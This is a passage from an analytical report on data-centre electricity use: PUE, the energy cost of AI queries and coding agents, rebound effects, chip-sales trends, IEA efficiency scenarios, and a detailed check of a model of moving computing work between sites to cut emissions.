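Gains in buildings are easier to work out because PUE cannot fall below 1.0. Lowering PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts the overhead for each kilowatt-hour of computing by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2 kWh, and total use by a quarter, from 1.6 to 1.2 kWh. Removing the remaining overhead would save only a sixth of the 1.2 kWh, and no real building can remove all of it.

The best large sites now have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, while older sites and those that companies run for themselves have 1.5 to 1.7, according to the IEA. Most of the remaining savings are therefore in older buildings. These savings are hard to get because the cooling system and climate largely fix a site's PUE when it is built, and changing either later is expensive or impossible. Even if the average PUE of the world's data centres fell from its 2025 level of 1.38 to 1.0, their total energy use would fall by 28%, which would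 offset 2.3 years of growth at 15% a year. The forecast for 2030 already assumes part of that improvement.

Oviedo and colleagues cite savings of 15–20% from liquid cooling compared with air cooling. Google's buildings have only about 8% of overhead left to cut, so savings that large must come mostly from less efficient buildings or from the fans inside servers, which PUE counts as computing equipment.

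PUE is a poor guide to a site's overall efficiency because it can get worse when a data centre saves electricity. If servers use 100 units and overheads use 20, the PUE is 1.2. If better software then cuts the servers' use to 80 units while overheads stay at 20, total use falls by a sixth, but the PUE rises to 1.25.

### Heavier tasks

Each of these gains reduces the energy needed for a given task, but people are also giving AI more demanding tasks. The IEA estimated the electricity that GPUs use for five kinds of request.

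| Request | GPU electricity (Wh) | Multiple of the lightest |
|---|---|---|
| Text answer from a medium-sized model | 0.05 | 1 |
| Text answer from a large mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 | 6 |
| Agent without reasoning | 1.14 | 23 |
| Text answer with reasoning | 7.6 | 152 |
| Agent with reasoning | 50 | 1,000 |

A single answer with reasoning uses more energy than an agent without it because a reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. The two text answers of 0.05 and 7.6 Wh come from the same model with reasoning switched off and on. This model's gap is unusually wide. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average across the 40 open models in the AI Energy Score study.

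The order of the rows is more reliable than the values. The text figures come from AI Energy Score, whose one-at-a-time tests can overstate the energy use of a commercial service 4- to 20-fold, according to Oviedo and colleagues. The same benchmark has given 1.72 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size as the model in the top row, so the results depend heavily on settings and answer length. The agent figures are calculations for a task of four to six model calls, and the IEA presents them only as orders of magnitude.

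Estimates for commercial conditions show a smaller but still large spread. In Oviedo's simulation, a long query of about 5,000 output tokens uses 3.91 Wh, 13 times as much as an ordinary one. If 10% of one billion daily queries are long, total use rises from 0.7 to 1.7 GWh a day. Efficiency gains of 1.5- to 3-fold would reduce it to 0.8 GWh, roughly offsetting the shift to longer answers but not any growth in the number of queries.

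Agents that write software use much more energy. They send the model the whole record of their work at every step, so they read far more than they write. Epoch AI estimated that a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 2.5 Wh with the model GPT-4o and one of 100,000 tokens almost 40 Wh, so ten times the text takes about 16 times the energy. Caching avoids most of this energy use after the first reading, but *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input still dominates the cost of coding agents even with caching on. The agents were also poor at predicting how many tokens a task would take, which makes their energy use hard to plan for.

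Outsiders cannot measure a closed model's energy use directly, so researchers count tokens and multiply by an assumed energy per token. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) scaled an estimate for a median chatbot query up to his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) applies a similar model to one engineer's work over ten weeks and counts cached text again each time the agent reads it. Totals in the billions of tokens consist mostly of these repeats.

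Hausfather did the same with eight weeks of his own work. His 1,138 prompts to Claude Code led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached text that the model re-read. He assumed, in line with Anthropic's prices, that re-reading a token takes a tenth of the energy of reading it for the first time. At that ratio, caching cuts input energy by about 87%. The total still came to around 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh depending on the method and assumptions.

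Couch's median session used about 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600 Wh, but Hausfather's involved some 17 times as many tokens, so their energy per token was similar. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agentic session uses 27 times the energy of a typical chat session on the same model, and a heavy one more than 100 times. Hausfather's ratio of 600 is much higher, partly because he compares single prompts and uses agents far more intensively than most people.

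A small share of agentic prompts can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Suppose, for simplicity, that every chat prompt uses the Gemini median, which fell from 7.9 Wh in 2024 to 0.24 Wh a year later. If one prompt in 20 then became an agentic one using 150 Wh, the average would rise to about 7.7 Wh, erasing nearly all of the 33-fold gain. At 60 Wh, the bottom of Hausfather's range, about one prompt in eight would have the same effect.

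## Whether efficiency gains have lowered total electricity use

Efficiency gains have previously held data centres' electricity use almost flat while computing grew several-fold, as *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., *Science*, 2020) documented. The world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%, according to *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020), a co-author's summary. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

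Compute instances grew by 26% a year. Keeping electricity use flat would have required cutting the electricity used per instance by 21% a year, and the actual cut was about 20%. Efficiency gains offset nearly all the growth in computing for eight years, which is the strongest evidence that they might do so again.

### How electricity use stayed flat

Data centre electricity use doubled between 2001 and 2006, and researchers wondered whether it would double again by 2011. Growth slowed instead, partly because data centres had been so wasteful to begin with. In the 2000s, American servers ran at low loads and drew a lot of power when idle, and a PUE of 2 to 3 was common, according to the *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* (Shehabi, 2025).

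One reason was virtualisation, software that lets one physical server run several virtual machines. It saves electricity because idle servers draw so much power. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), a server in 2010 drew about 60% of its maximum power when idle. Ten such servers at 10% load would each draw 64% of the maximum, as much in total as 6.4 servers at full power. Two servers at 50% load could do the same work while drawing 80% each, as much as 1.6 servers at full power, a saving of three-quarters.

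Masanet and colleagues, quoted by IFLScience, found that a typical server's electricity use per computation had also fallen, by a factor of four since 2010, mostly because of better processors and lower idle power.

Companies also moved work out of enterprise data centres, which they run for their own use. Some of it went to hyperscale sites, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon operate, and some to colocation and service providers, which rent out space or computing. According to the IEA, enterprise sites run at less than 20% load with a PUE of around 2, while the best hyperscale sites reach 50% load and a PUE just under 1.15. If servers draw 35% of their maximum power when idle, moving work from a site at 20% load to one at 50%, with those PUEs, cuts its electricity use by about two-thirds, even with identical chips.

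The table compares the starting point for each of these savings with the position now. Most of the figures are the IEA's.

| Source of savings | Earlier position | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Virtualisation | Many lightly loaded servers | Already very widely used; the IEA expects only modest further savings |
| Lower idle power | About 60% of maximum in 2010 | About 35% in modern servers |
| Moving work out of enterprise sites | 85% of capacity in enterprise sites in 2005 | 28% in 2024 |
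| Better PUE | 2–3 common in the 2000s | World average of 1.38 in 2025 |
| Better processors | Electricity per computation down fourfold since 2010 | Still improving, though more slowly |

Only better processors can keep producing large savings every year. Other efficiency gains are mostly one-off, and the IEA wrote in 2025 that the industry had "mostly tapped" the move away from enterprise sites. Enterprise sites used 115 TWh in 2025. By a rough calculation, they would have used about 40 TWh at hyperscale loads and PUE, a saving of about 75 TWh. The whole sector's electricity use rose by about 70 TWh that year, so completing the move would offset roughly one year of growth.

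The plateau is an estimate, because few governments require data centres to report their electricity use. The IEA's figures show a slowdown but no plateau, with use growing by 3% a year from 2005 to 2015, or about a third over the decade. They imply a total of about 165 TWh in 2014, compared with around 200 TWh from Masanet's figures.

In 2020, Masanet's team wrote that further efficiency gains could absorb the next doubling of compute instances with a negligible increase in electricity use, Data Center Dynamics reported. But they urged governments to help prolong the trend with stronger efficiency standards and financial incentives, according to Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020). Even if they were right, their forecast extended only to about 2021, because compute instances growing at 26% a year double in three years.

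### Why growth resumed

The IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, accelerating sharply from about 2017. AI accounts for only part of this growth. Data centres' annual use rose by about 250 TWh between 2014 and 2024, and servers with accelerators used about 62 TWh in 2024, excluding their share of cooling. Even if none of that use existed in 2014, it would equal about a quarter of the increase.

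Ordinary computing therefore caused much of the growth, and slower efficiency gains probably contributed. The number of servers grew by 8% a year after 2015, up from 4% in the decade before, as cloud computing, streaming and social media spread. Yet internet traffic and mobile subscriptions, two rough measures of demand, grew more slowly after 2015. Several efficiency trends also slowed, including the move away from enterprise data centres.

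American data centres followed the same course. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory whose method the IEA adapted, estimated that their use rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023, or 13% a year. The laboratory's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), put 2024 use at 192 TWh, up 14% in a year, which implies that it lowered the 2023 figure to about 168 TWh. The average American PUE improved from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, enough to offset about six months of growth at the 14% rate. Smith's team concludes that chips keep getting more efficient but demand for computing has more than cancelled the gains.

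Smith and colleagues' central projection for US data centres in 2030 is 649 TWh, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. This is about 50% higher than the IEA's 2025 projection of 426 TWh, although the two models are similar. They attribute the gap mainly to different assumptions about how many servers and accelerators manufacturers will ship. They also assume that every custom AI chip made for American companies is installed in the United States, which may overstate the number there.

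New AI sites lack the waste that made the 2010s savings possible. Smith's team estimates that American sites serving AI had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 and expects it to fall only to 1.136 in 2030. In their central case, an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, though some industry experts told them it could draw up to 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly.

Servers running at low load may be an exception. The IEA describes AI servers as already highly utilised, but Smith and colleagues assume that servers answering users' requests will average only 20% load in 2030, because operators must install enough of them for the busiest hours. If an idle server draws 20% of its rated power, the figure Smith and colleagues use, and a fully busy one draws all of it, raising the load from 20% to 40% would cut the electricity used per unit of work by 28%.

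Running servers at higher load would lower total electricity use only if operators bought fewer servers. If the number of servers stays the same, higher load raises electricity use. One of the Berkeley scenarios assumes 30% load and 30% idle power on the same number of machines, and total American data centre use in 2030 rises from 649 to 782 TWh.

### Cheaper tasks and the rebound effect

Efficiency and total electricity use have diverged most for AI. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to the same kind of task in both years, the number of tasks would have been at least 15 times higher than in 2024.

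The IEA also reports that major model providers had three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times the revenue. A 15-fold rise in tasks would therefore mean that each user ran five times as many on average. Training, video and agents probably account for much of the electricity instead, so the 15-fold figure is best read as a measure of how far growth in demand exceeded efficiency gains.

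The IEA says that efficiency is encouraging wider adoption of AI by lowering its cost, and calls this the Jevons paradox. Wider adoption alone is only a rebound effect. It becomes the Jevons paradox if the extra use consumes more electricity than efficiency saves, which the IEA does not estimate.

Economists measure how strongly use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, written *ε*. If the price of a task falls by a factor of *k*, the number of tasks rises by a factor of *k*^*ε*. If the energy per task falls by the same factor as the price, total electricity use changes by a factor of

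***k*^(*ε* − 1)**

The paradox therefore requires an elasticity above 1. If the price and energy use of each unit of computing both fell tenfold, an elasticity of 0.8 would cut total electricity use by 37%, while an elasticity of 1.2 would raise it by 58%. So a small error in the estimated elasticity can change the forecast from a large saving to a large increase.

A rise in AI use does not by itself show whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because use also rises for other reasons. Suppose the number of tasks rose 15-fold while the price per task fell tenfold. If the lower price caused the whole increase, the elasticity is about 1.2 and efficiency raised electricity use. But if better models and new customers would have raised use by 50% at the old price, the lower price accounts for a tenfold rise, so the elasticity is exactly 1 and efficiency left electricity use unchanged. If other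 causes account for more than that 50%, efficiency kept electricity use below what it would otherwise have been, although the total still grew.

The fivefold rise in revenue does not establish that the elasticity of demand is above 1. A lower price raises revenue only if elasticity is above 1, provided nothing else changes. But the number of users tripled over the same period and companies launched more capable products, which could also have raised revenue.

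The size of the price fall is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. Combined with a 15-fold rise in use, these falls imply elasticities of 1.2 and 0.4 respectively.

A convincing test would need a price cut that was not a response to demand, such as one provider lowering the price of one model while the prices of similar models stayed the same. Researchers would have to subtract use by customers who switched from another model, since switching adds little to total use. They would also have to show that efficiency made the lower price possible, because companies also cut prices to win customers.

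The size of the rebound also depends on the kind of efficiency. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its servers, at $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, that is about $9,000 a year, while a kilowatt drawn all year costs about $700 at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity is therefore about 7% of the cost of computing, leaving aside staff and maintenance. Halving the electricity bill through better cooling or power supply would lower the total cost by less than 4%, which would attract few new customers. A chip that does twice the work for the same price and power would halve the total cost per unit of computing, so the response could be much larger.

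When a data centre's grid connection limits its computing capacity, the operator can use all the power saved by better cooling for extra computing, even if prices stay the same. A data centre with a 100-megawatt connection can run 77 megawatts of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.3 and 87 megawatts at 1.15, so an operator with customers waiting could install 13% more servers.

### What chip sales show

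Chip sales allow a clearer split between growth and efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The power those chips draw grows more slowly, because each new generation does more work per watt:

**growth in power = growth in computing power / growth in performance per watt**

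The leading chips improve their performance per watt by 30–40% a year, while the total computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold. The electrical power that new chips need therefore still grows by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year (2.5 divided by 1.4 or 1.3). On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, better chips offset between 29% and 37% of the growth in computing power.

This calculation assumes that the average chip sold improves as fast as the leading ones. It also measures computing power rather than useful output, which can grow faster. Epoch AI found that the installed chips' capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. The faster growth in capacity lowers the energy per agent task, but the chips draw about the same power, so the estimate of electricity demand does not change.

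The figure of 1.8 to 1.9 applies to new sales, and the total stock of running chips can grow at a different rate. Suppose AI sites use 100 units of electricity and new chips add 50, an increase of 50%, as in 2025. If additions then grow 1.85-fold a year, total use rises by 62% the next year (92.5 units on top of 150) and by 71% the year after. If no chips are retired, growth in total use gradually approaches the growth in sales. If sales kept growing at the present rate, AI sites' electricity use would therefore grow by a larger percentage each year.

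The IEA projects a slowdown instead, to an average of about 25% a year. It assumes that annual accelerator shipments will grow 17% a year, reaching 2.2 times their 2025 level in 2030. The comparison with Epoch AI's figure is inexact because the IEA counts chips, and newer chips tend to be larger and draw more power. Smith and colleagues report that industry forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 have recently fallen by as much as half, while revenue forecasts have risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips.

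Bigger chips cannot close the gap, however. At 1.8-fold growth a year, the combined power draw of the chips sold each year would rise about 18-fold in five years. If only 2.2 times as many chips were sold, the average chip would have to draw eight times as much power. The IEA's projection therefore depends on sales slowing soon, and shortages of memory and grid connections are good reasons to expect this.

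Epoch AI reports that growth in sales has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

### How much extra efficiency could save

The IEA's High Efficiency Case is the best available estimate of what efficiency could save beyond the improvements already in its central projection, the Base Case. It assumes the same demand for services, but companies move more work from enterprise sites to larger ones, write more efficient software and choose models no larger than a task needs. In the 2025 version, they also use more custom chips, which outperform general-purpose processors on the work they were designed for. The April 2026 version adds a possible shift of some work to phones and other devices outside data centres.

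These measures save 8% of the Base Case's electricity use in 2030 and 15% in 2035. Those savings offset about a sixth of the growth from 2025 to 2030 and a quarter of the growth from 2025 to 2035. At the Base Case's growth rate up to 2030, an 8% saving delays growth by just under eight months.

The IEA's breakdown by type of site, in TWh, shows where the savings come from.

| Type of site | 2025 | 2030, Base | 2030, High Efficiency | 2035, Base | 2035, High Efficiency |
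|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 115 | 213 | 107 | 234 | 37 |
| Colocation and service provider | 170 | 355 | 371 | 492 | 495 |
| Hyperscale | 200 | 378 | 390 | 466 | 480 |
| All data centres | 485 | 945 | 868 | 1,193 | 1,013 |

The whole net saving comes from enterprise sites. Hyperscale, colocation and service-provider sites use slightly more electricity than in the Base Case because they take over the enterprise sites' work. Leaner models may save some electricity at these sites, but not enough to offset that extra work.

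The case therefore relies mainly on the move to larger sites that helped in the 2010s, which the IEA regards as mostly complete. The move could still produce savings relative to the Base Case, which has enterprise electricity use nearly doubling by 2030. To achieve the 2030 saving, companies would mainly have to avoid expanding their own sites. The 2035 saving would require them to close most of those sites, since the sites' electricity use would have to fall by two-thirds from today's level.

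The projected saving from efficiency has also shrunk. In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres would use about 800 TWh in 2030 in its High Efficiency Case, roughly 145 TWh less than in its Base Case. A year later, the gap was 77 TWh. The IEA says the two cases now diverge later because of strong investment and the spread of energy-intensive uses such as agents.

Electricity use does not level off by 2035 in any case in the IEA's April 2026 report. The 2025 report had one such case, the Headwinds Case, in which use settled at around 700 TWh. Efficiency offset most of the growth in that case because companies struggled to make money from AI and cut their investment, so the plateau depended on weaker demand.

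The High Efficiency Case assumes the same demand for services as the Base Case, so it leaves out any rebound. Cheaper services would probably raise that demand, and a 9% increase in computing would cancel the whole saving for 2030.

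## A calculation of what moving work between sites can save

Extra efficiency would offset only part of the growth in electricity use, so cutting emissions also depends on running the work on cleaner power. Spatial shifting does this by moving work between existing data centres. In 2025 Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, concluded that it could realistically cut emissions by about 5%, too little to make up for the expansion of data centres. He kept that conclusion when he revised the paper in June 2026, but the figures below are from the October 2025 version.

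Other researchers had simulated shifting work hour by hour, while Vanderbauwhede wrote a formula that uses yearly averages. The formula leaves out a lot, but anyone can check it with a calculator and see which assumptions matter most.

### The inputs

The model sorts data centres into a group on high-carbon grids and a group on low-carbon grids. It then compares their yearly emissions with and without moving work from the first group to the second. The table lists the model's main inputs and their values in the paper's solar scenario.

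| Input | Meaning | Solar scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Share of computing capacity in use | 83% |
| Idle power | Power an idle server draws, as a share of its active power | 30% |
| Movable share | Part of the high-carbon sites' work that could run elsewhere | 20% |
| Share of time | Part of the year in which that work can move | 52% |
| C_hi | Yearly operating emissions of a fully busy server at a high-carbon site | 18,978 kg |
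| C_lo | The same at a low-carbon site | 1,896 kg |
| Embodied emissions | Per server per year, including a share of the building | 2,066 kg |

C_hi and C_lo depend on the carbon intensity at each site. A server that draws 4.55 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.16 uses about 46,200 kWh in a year of continuous work. At 41 g per kilowatt-hour, the intensity of solar power, it causes 1,896 kg of emissions.

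If both groups have the same number of servers and moving data uses no energy, the equations reduce to:

**yearly saving per high-carbon server = load × movable share × (1 − idle power) × (C_hi − C_lo) × share of time**

Idle power lowers the saving because a server draws 30% of its active power even without work. Moving work to an idle server at another site therefore shifts only the remaining 70% of the active power. In the model, free capacity at the low-carbon sites also limits how much work can move.

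### The ceiling

To find the most that shifting could ever save, Vanderbauwhede considers an ideal case. Two sites of equal size run at the same load, which is no more than half their capacity. Idle servers draw no power, embodied emissions are zero, and all the work can move all the time. Before the move, the sites' emissions are the load times (C_hi + C_lo). Afterwards the low-carbon site does everything, and emissions are the load times 2 × C_lo. The saving, as a share of the original emissions, is

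**(C_hi − C_lo) / (C_hi + C_lo)**

For work moved from the United States, at 369 g per kilowatt-hour, to the United Kingdom, at 211 g, this gives 158/580, or 27%.

That percentage is of the two sites' combined emissions, and half the work was already in the United Kingdom. Emissions from the work that moves fall by 158/369, or 43%.

Above half load, the low-carbon site fills up before all the work has moved, so the maximum saving is multiplied by (1 − load) / load. At 83% load that factor is a fifth, which cuts the maximum saving for the American and British sites from 27% to 5.4%, before accounting for idle power, embodied emissions or limits on when work can move.

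### Following the sun and the wind

The solar scenario has four data centres, each with a maximum power of 300 MW and a normal load of 250 MW, of which 50 MW can move. Vanderbauwhede took this layout from Lindberg, Lesieutre and Roald, who had proposed shifting work to reduce emissions and treated it as a problem of optimising the grid's costs. He places the sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. The first three run mostly on solar power for eight hours a day and mostly on fossil fuels for the other sixteen, while the French site runs on nuclear power at night and counts as low-carbon around the clock.

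If the three sunny periods followed one another without a gap, two sites would always be clean and two dirty, and 100 MW could move 100% of the time. But the British site gets only 1,524 hours of sunshine a year and the German one 1,665, compared with the 2,920 that eight hours a day would give. Correcting for this lowers that share to 83%. Britain and Germany also have their daylight at nearly the same time. When the sun shines on both, only the American site has work to send. When it is dark everywhere, only the French site can receive any. To allow for the overlap, Vanderbauwhede multiplies the 83% by five-eighths, which gives 52%.

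With these inputs, moving work all the time would save 1,993 kg a year for each server at a high-carbon site. The two high-carbon sites have a total of 113,680 servers, so the saving would be 227 kilotonnes (kt) a year, and 52% of that is 118 kt. The four sites emit 2,566 kt a year without shifting, so the saving is 4.6%. The next table starts from the ideal ceiling for the same carbon intensities and adds one assumption at a time.

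| Assumption added | Saving |
|---|---|
| Ideal case | 82% |
| Sites run at 83% load | 16% |
| Idle servers draw 30% of active power | 10.8% |
| Embodied emissions count | 8.8% |
| Work can move only 52% of the time | 4.6% |

Load reduces the saving most, by a factor of five, and the limit on time nearly halves it. The difference in carbon intensity barely reduces it, because the dirty power in this scenario is ten times as carbon-intensive as the clean power.

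The wind scenario replaces France with Spain. Vanderbauwhede first assumes that two of the four sites have plenty of wind at any moment, then reduces the share of time with plenty of wind because wind farms produce only 30–40% of their maximum output on average, and again because windy weather tends to cover several European countries at once. The saving is 5.3%, larger than in the solar scenario mainly because wind power, at 11 g per kilowatt-hour, is cleaner than solar.

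Moving data between sites also uses energy. Vanderbauwhede cites estimates of this overhead from 0.5% to 100%, along with evidence that networks draw almost the same power however much traffic they carry. He sets the overhead to zero in both scenarios. An overhead of 1% would barely change the solar result, but one of about 48% would cancel the saving.

### Moving work between supercomputers

Scientific computing centres look like better candidates, because many of their jobs can wait and the centres already share work. Vanderbauwhede modelled moving jobs from a centre in Taiwan, where the carbon intensity of electricity averages 642 g per kilowatt-hour, to one in northern Sweden, where it is 36 g, and from an American laboratory to a British centre.

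| Route | Free capacity at the receiving site | Work moved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Sweden | 50% | As much as fits, all year | 30.5% |
| Taiwan to Sweden | 20% | As much as fits, all year | 13.6% |
| Taiwan to Sweden | 20% | A quarter, half the time | 6.8% |
| United States to United Kingdom | 20% | As much as fits, all year | 6.5% |
| United States to United Kingdom | 20% | A quarter, half the time | 3.3% |

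The 30.5% saving requires a Swedish centre that stands half empty all year and a Taiwanese one that is full. Vanderbauwhede included it to show how unrealistic the assumptions must be before the saving becomes large. He considers the 3.3% case the most realistic, because large datasets, software licences and privacy rules tie many scientific jobs to one place.

### Discrepancies in the paper

The paper's text and tables disagree in several places. An AI server's embodied emissions are 5,730 kg a year in the text but 2,066 kg in the table. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also gives 0.45 kt a year per megawatt, and 2,066 kg for a 4.55 kW server works out to the same figure. With 5,730 kg, the solar saving would be 3.5%.

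In the text, fossil-heavy power emits 448 g per kilowatt-hour in the solar scenario and 531 g in the wind scenario, but the emissions in the table imply about 410 g and 377 g. The share of time for wind is 63% in the text and 54% in the table. Using the text's figures for wind would raise the saving in that scenario from 5.3% to 6.7%.

Another problem is that the model treats 250 MW out of 300 MW as a load of 83%. Because idle servers also draw power, a site at 83% load would draw about 265 MW, and moving a fifth of its work would lower its draw by 35 MW, not 50 MW. If the megawatts in the original layout are power draw, the load is 76%, and moving 50 MW saves 6.9%. The commercial scenarios therefore give savings of about 3% to 7%, depending on which figures are used. This range supports "about 5%" as a rough estimate but not a precise one.

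The supercomputer results are less certain. The British centre's tabulated emissions correspond to 124 g per kilowatt-hour, but the text gives 211 g. Using 211 g cuts the most realistic saving from 3.3% to 1.8%. The American laboratory's emissions are too low because they leave out cooling and other overheads. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede, 2025) gives a PUE of 1.35 for that laboratory. Applying this raises the saving to 2.8%, if the British building has no overheads at all.

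### Spare capacity and what it costs

In the solar scenario, the 20% of AI work that can move is just enough to fill the free capacity at the receiving sites. Saving would not increase if 50% or 100% of the work could move. It can grow only if the sites have more free capacity or the work can move for more of the year.

At half load, with all the work movable, the saving rises to 18%, or to 34% if the work can move all the time. The saving therefore depends heavily on spare capacity, but a company that runs its sites at half load needs two-thirds more servers for the same computing than one that runs them at 83%. The extra servers add embodied emissions and idle power use. The next table applies the model's inputs to fleets of different sizes that do the same amount of computing and move as much work as will fit.

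| Load | Saving, moving 52% of the time | Total emissions (kt) | Saving, moving all the time | Total emissions (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 2,765 | 34% | 2,221 |
| 67% | 10% | 2,567 | 20% | 2,295 |
| 83% | 4.6% | 2,448 | 8.8% | 2,339 |
| 100% | 0% | 2,369 | 0% | 2,369 |

A fleet at 83% load that moves no work emits 2,566 kt. The half-loaded fleet, which moves work 52% of the time, emits 8% more, even though shifting cuts its own emissions by 18%. It would have to move work about 70% of the time to match the busier fleet's emissions. Anyone reporting a large percentage saving from shifting should therefore say how much spare capacity it required and whether the baseline included the spare servers.

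The fleet in the bottom row has the lowest emissions of any that can move work only 52% of the time. No operator can run at 100% load, because demand varies and machines break down, but in this model, filling free servers with work and buying fewer of them saves more than keeping them free for shifting. Operators can still save emissions by moving work in quiet hours to servers they have to keep for busy hours anyway, because the embodied emissions and idle power of those servers are already in the total.

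The location of the spare capacity also matters. In the half-loaded fleet, many of the extra servers sit idle on high-carbon grids. A spare server at a site that always has low-carbon power adds about 2.6 tonnes a year in embodied emissions and idle power. Moving a full year of work to it from a high-carbon site saves 12 tonnes, so the server offsets its own emissions if it is busy with such work 22% of the time.

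Buying the spare server is much harder to justify financially. At the IEA's $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt for an advanced AI data centre, the server and its share of the building cost roughly $200,000. Even if the server were busy with transferred work all year for five years, the company would pay around $4,000 for every tonne of emissions avoided. It would make more sense to move the work permanently and stop buying servers for the high-carbon site. Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede suggest adding capacity more cheaply by sending servers retired from centres in carbon-intensive regions to centres on clean grids. The old machines need more electricity for the same work, but this adds little carbon where the electricity is nearly carbon-free.

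### Idle power in practice

The 30% assumption for idle power has a large effect on how much energy spare servers use, and newer measurements allow a partial check. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. They found two kinds of idleness. One of the chips, Nvidia's L40S, drew about 110 W when it had a program loaded but nothing to do, and about 35 W after the program had ended, or roughly 31% and 10% of its rated maximum of 350 W.

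Vanderbauwhede's idle power figure of 30% therefore fits a GPU that keeps an AI model loaded. If operators unloaded models at sites that had sent their work away, and at receiving sites until work arrived, idle power could fall towards 10% and the solar saving would rise from 4.6% to 6.1%, though the rest of the server may not power down as far as the GPU. Operators would have to unload the models because leaving a GPU inactive may not reduce its power enough. In a controlled test, Lei and colleagues found that a loaded GPU's power was still high after 34 minutes of inactivity.

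Servers that answer users' requests have the most idle time. At the university, GPUs doing this work were loaded but inactive for 61% of the time they had a program running, and used 48% of their energy in that state. GPUs doing training used 6% of their energy that way. When Lei and colleagues replayed records of requests to commercial services on a small set of GPUs, between 7% and 65% of the energy went to inactive periods, depending on the service.

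This suggests that a load of 83% is too high for many AI services. The Berkeley Lab projection assumes a 20% load for servers that answer requests. At that load the receiving sites have plenty of spare capacity, and if all the work could move, this would save 9% in the solar scenario. That is half of what it would save at 50% load, because idle power and embodied emissions, which shifting cannot reduce, make up more of the total at low load.

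Operators may save more by rearranging work inside one building. Lei and colleagues replayed recorded requests to a Microsoft coding service on eight GPUs, concentrating the work on a few chips and slowing down the others. The GPUs used 44% less energy, but response times for the slowest requests rose by 80% or more. Such a large saving is unlikely elsewhere, because this service had the largest share of inactive time of those they replayed. Rearranging work in this way would cut electricity use as well as emissions.

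### What the averages leave out

The model multiplies a site's average load by its average carbon intensity, which is correct only if the site is equally busy in clean and dirty hours. Suppose a site has electricity at 100 g per kilowatt-hour for half the day and 500 g for the other half, and that its idle servers draw no power. If it runs at 100% load in the clean hours and 60% in the dirty hours, its average load is 80% and its average intensity is 300 g. Multiplying the averages gives 240 g for each kilowatt-hour of capacity, but the true figure is 200 g, or 17% lower. Temporal shifting moves work into cleaner hours, so the model cannot estimate what it saves. The 5% is an estimate for spatial shifting alone.

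Vanderbauwhede acknowledges that other omissions make the result too optimistic. The model assumes that a clean site stays as clean when extra work arrives. That is true only while the grid has wind or solar output that would otherwise be curtailed, and curtailment is only 1.5–4% in most large renewable markets, according to IEA figures he cites. If gas plants supply the extra power at the receiving site, and gas plants at the sending site cut back by the same amount, moving the work saves no carbon, however much the two grids' average carbon intensities differ.

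Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede defend using average carbon intensity on the grounds that, over many years, a grid will supply additional load from a mix of power sources much like its average one. This argument is reasonable for a computing centre that will run for 20 years, but much weaker for 50 MW that moves to a site for a few hours, since nobody builds a power plant for it. *A Guide to Reducing Carbon Emissions through Data Center Geographical Load Shifting* (2021) therefore compares several signals that operators could follow, including marginal emissions at each location on the grid.

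### Against the growth of data centres

If capacity grows 22% a year, the rate Vanderbauwhede uses, the solar scenario's saving offsets less than three months of growth. Even the 34% saving, which requires half-empty sites and work that can be moved at any time, offsets only about two years of growth, before counting the extra servers.

Vanderbauwhede's paper also overstates growth by giving a worldwide capacity of 1,100 GW for 2030. Growing at 22% a year from the IEA's 114 GW in 2025, capacity would be about 310 GW in 2030 and would reach 1,100 GW only in the second half of the 2030s. The comparison between a 5% saving and 22% growth does not depend on when capacity reaches 1,100 GW.

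In Wadenstein and Vanderbauwhede's 20-year model of scientific computing centres, growth also outweighs steady gains in the efficiency of new servers and cleaner electricity. If a centre keeps the same computing capacity, its cumulative emissions begin to level off. If it expands by 15% a year, they keep rising steeply, even in northern Sweden, where most of the emissions come from making the hardware. At 50% a year, close to the current growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres, cumulative emissions after 20 years are at least 100 times what they would be without expansion.

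## Simulations of shifting work in time and place

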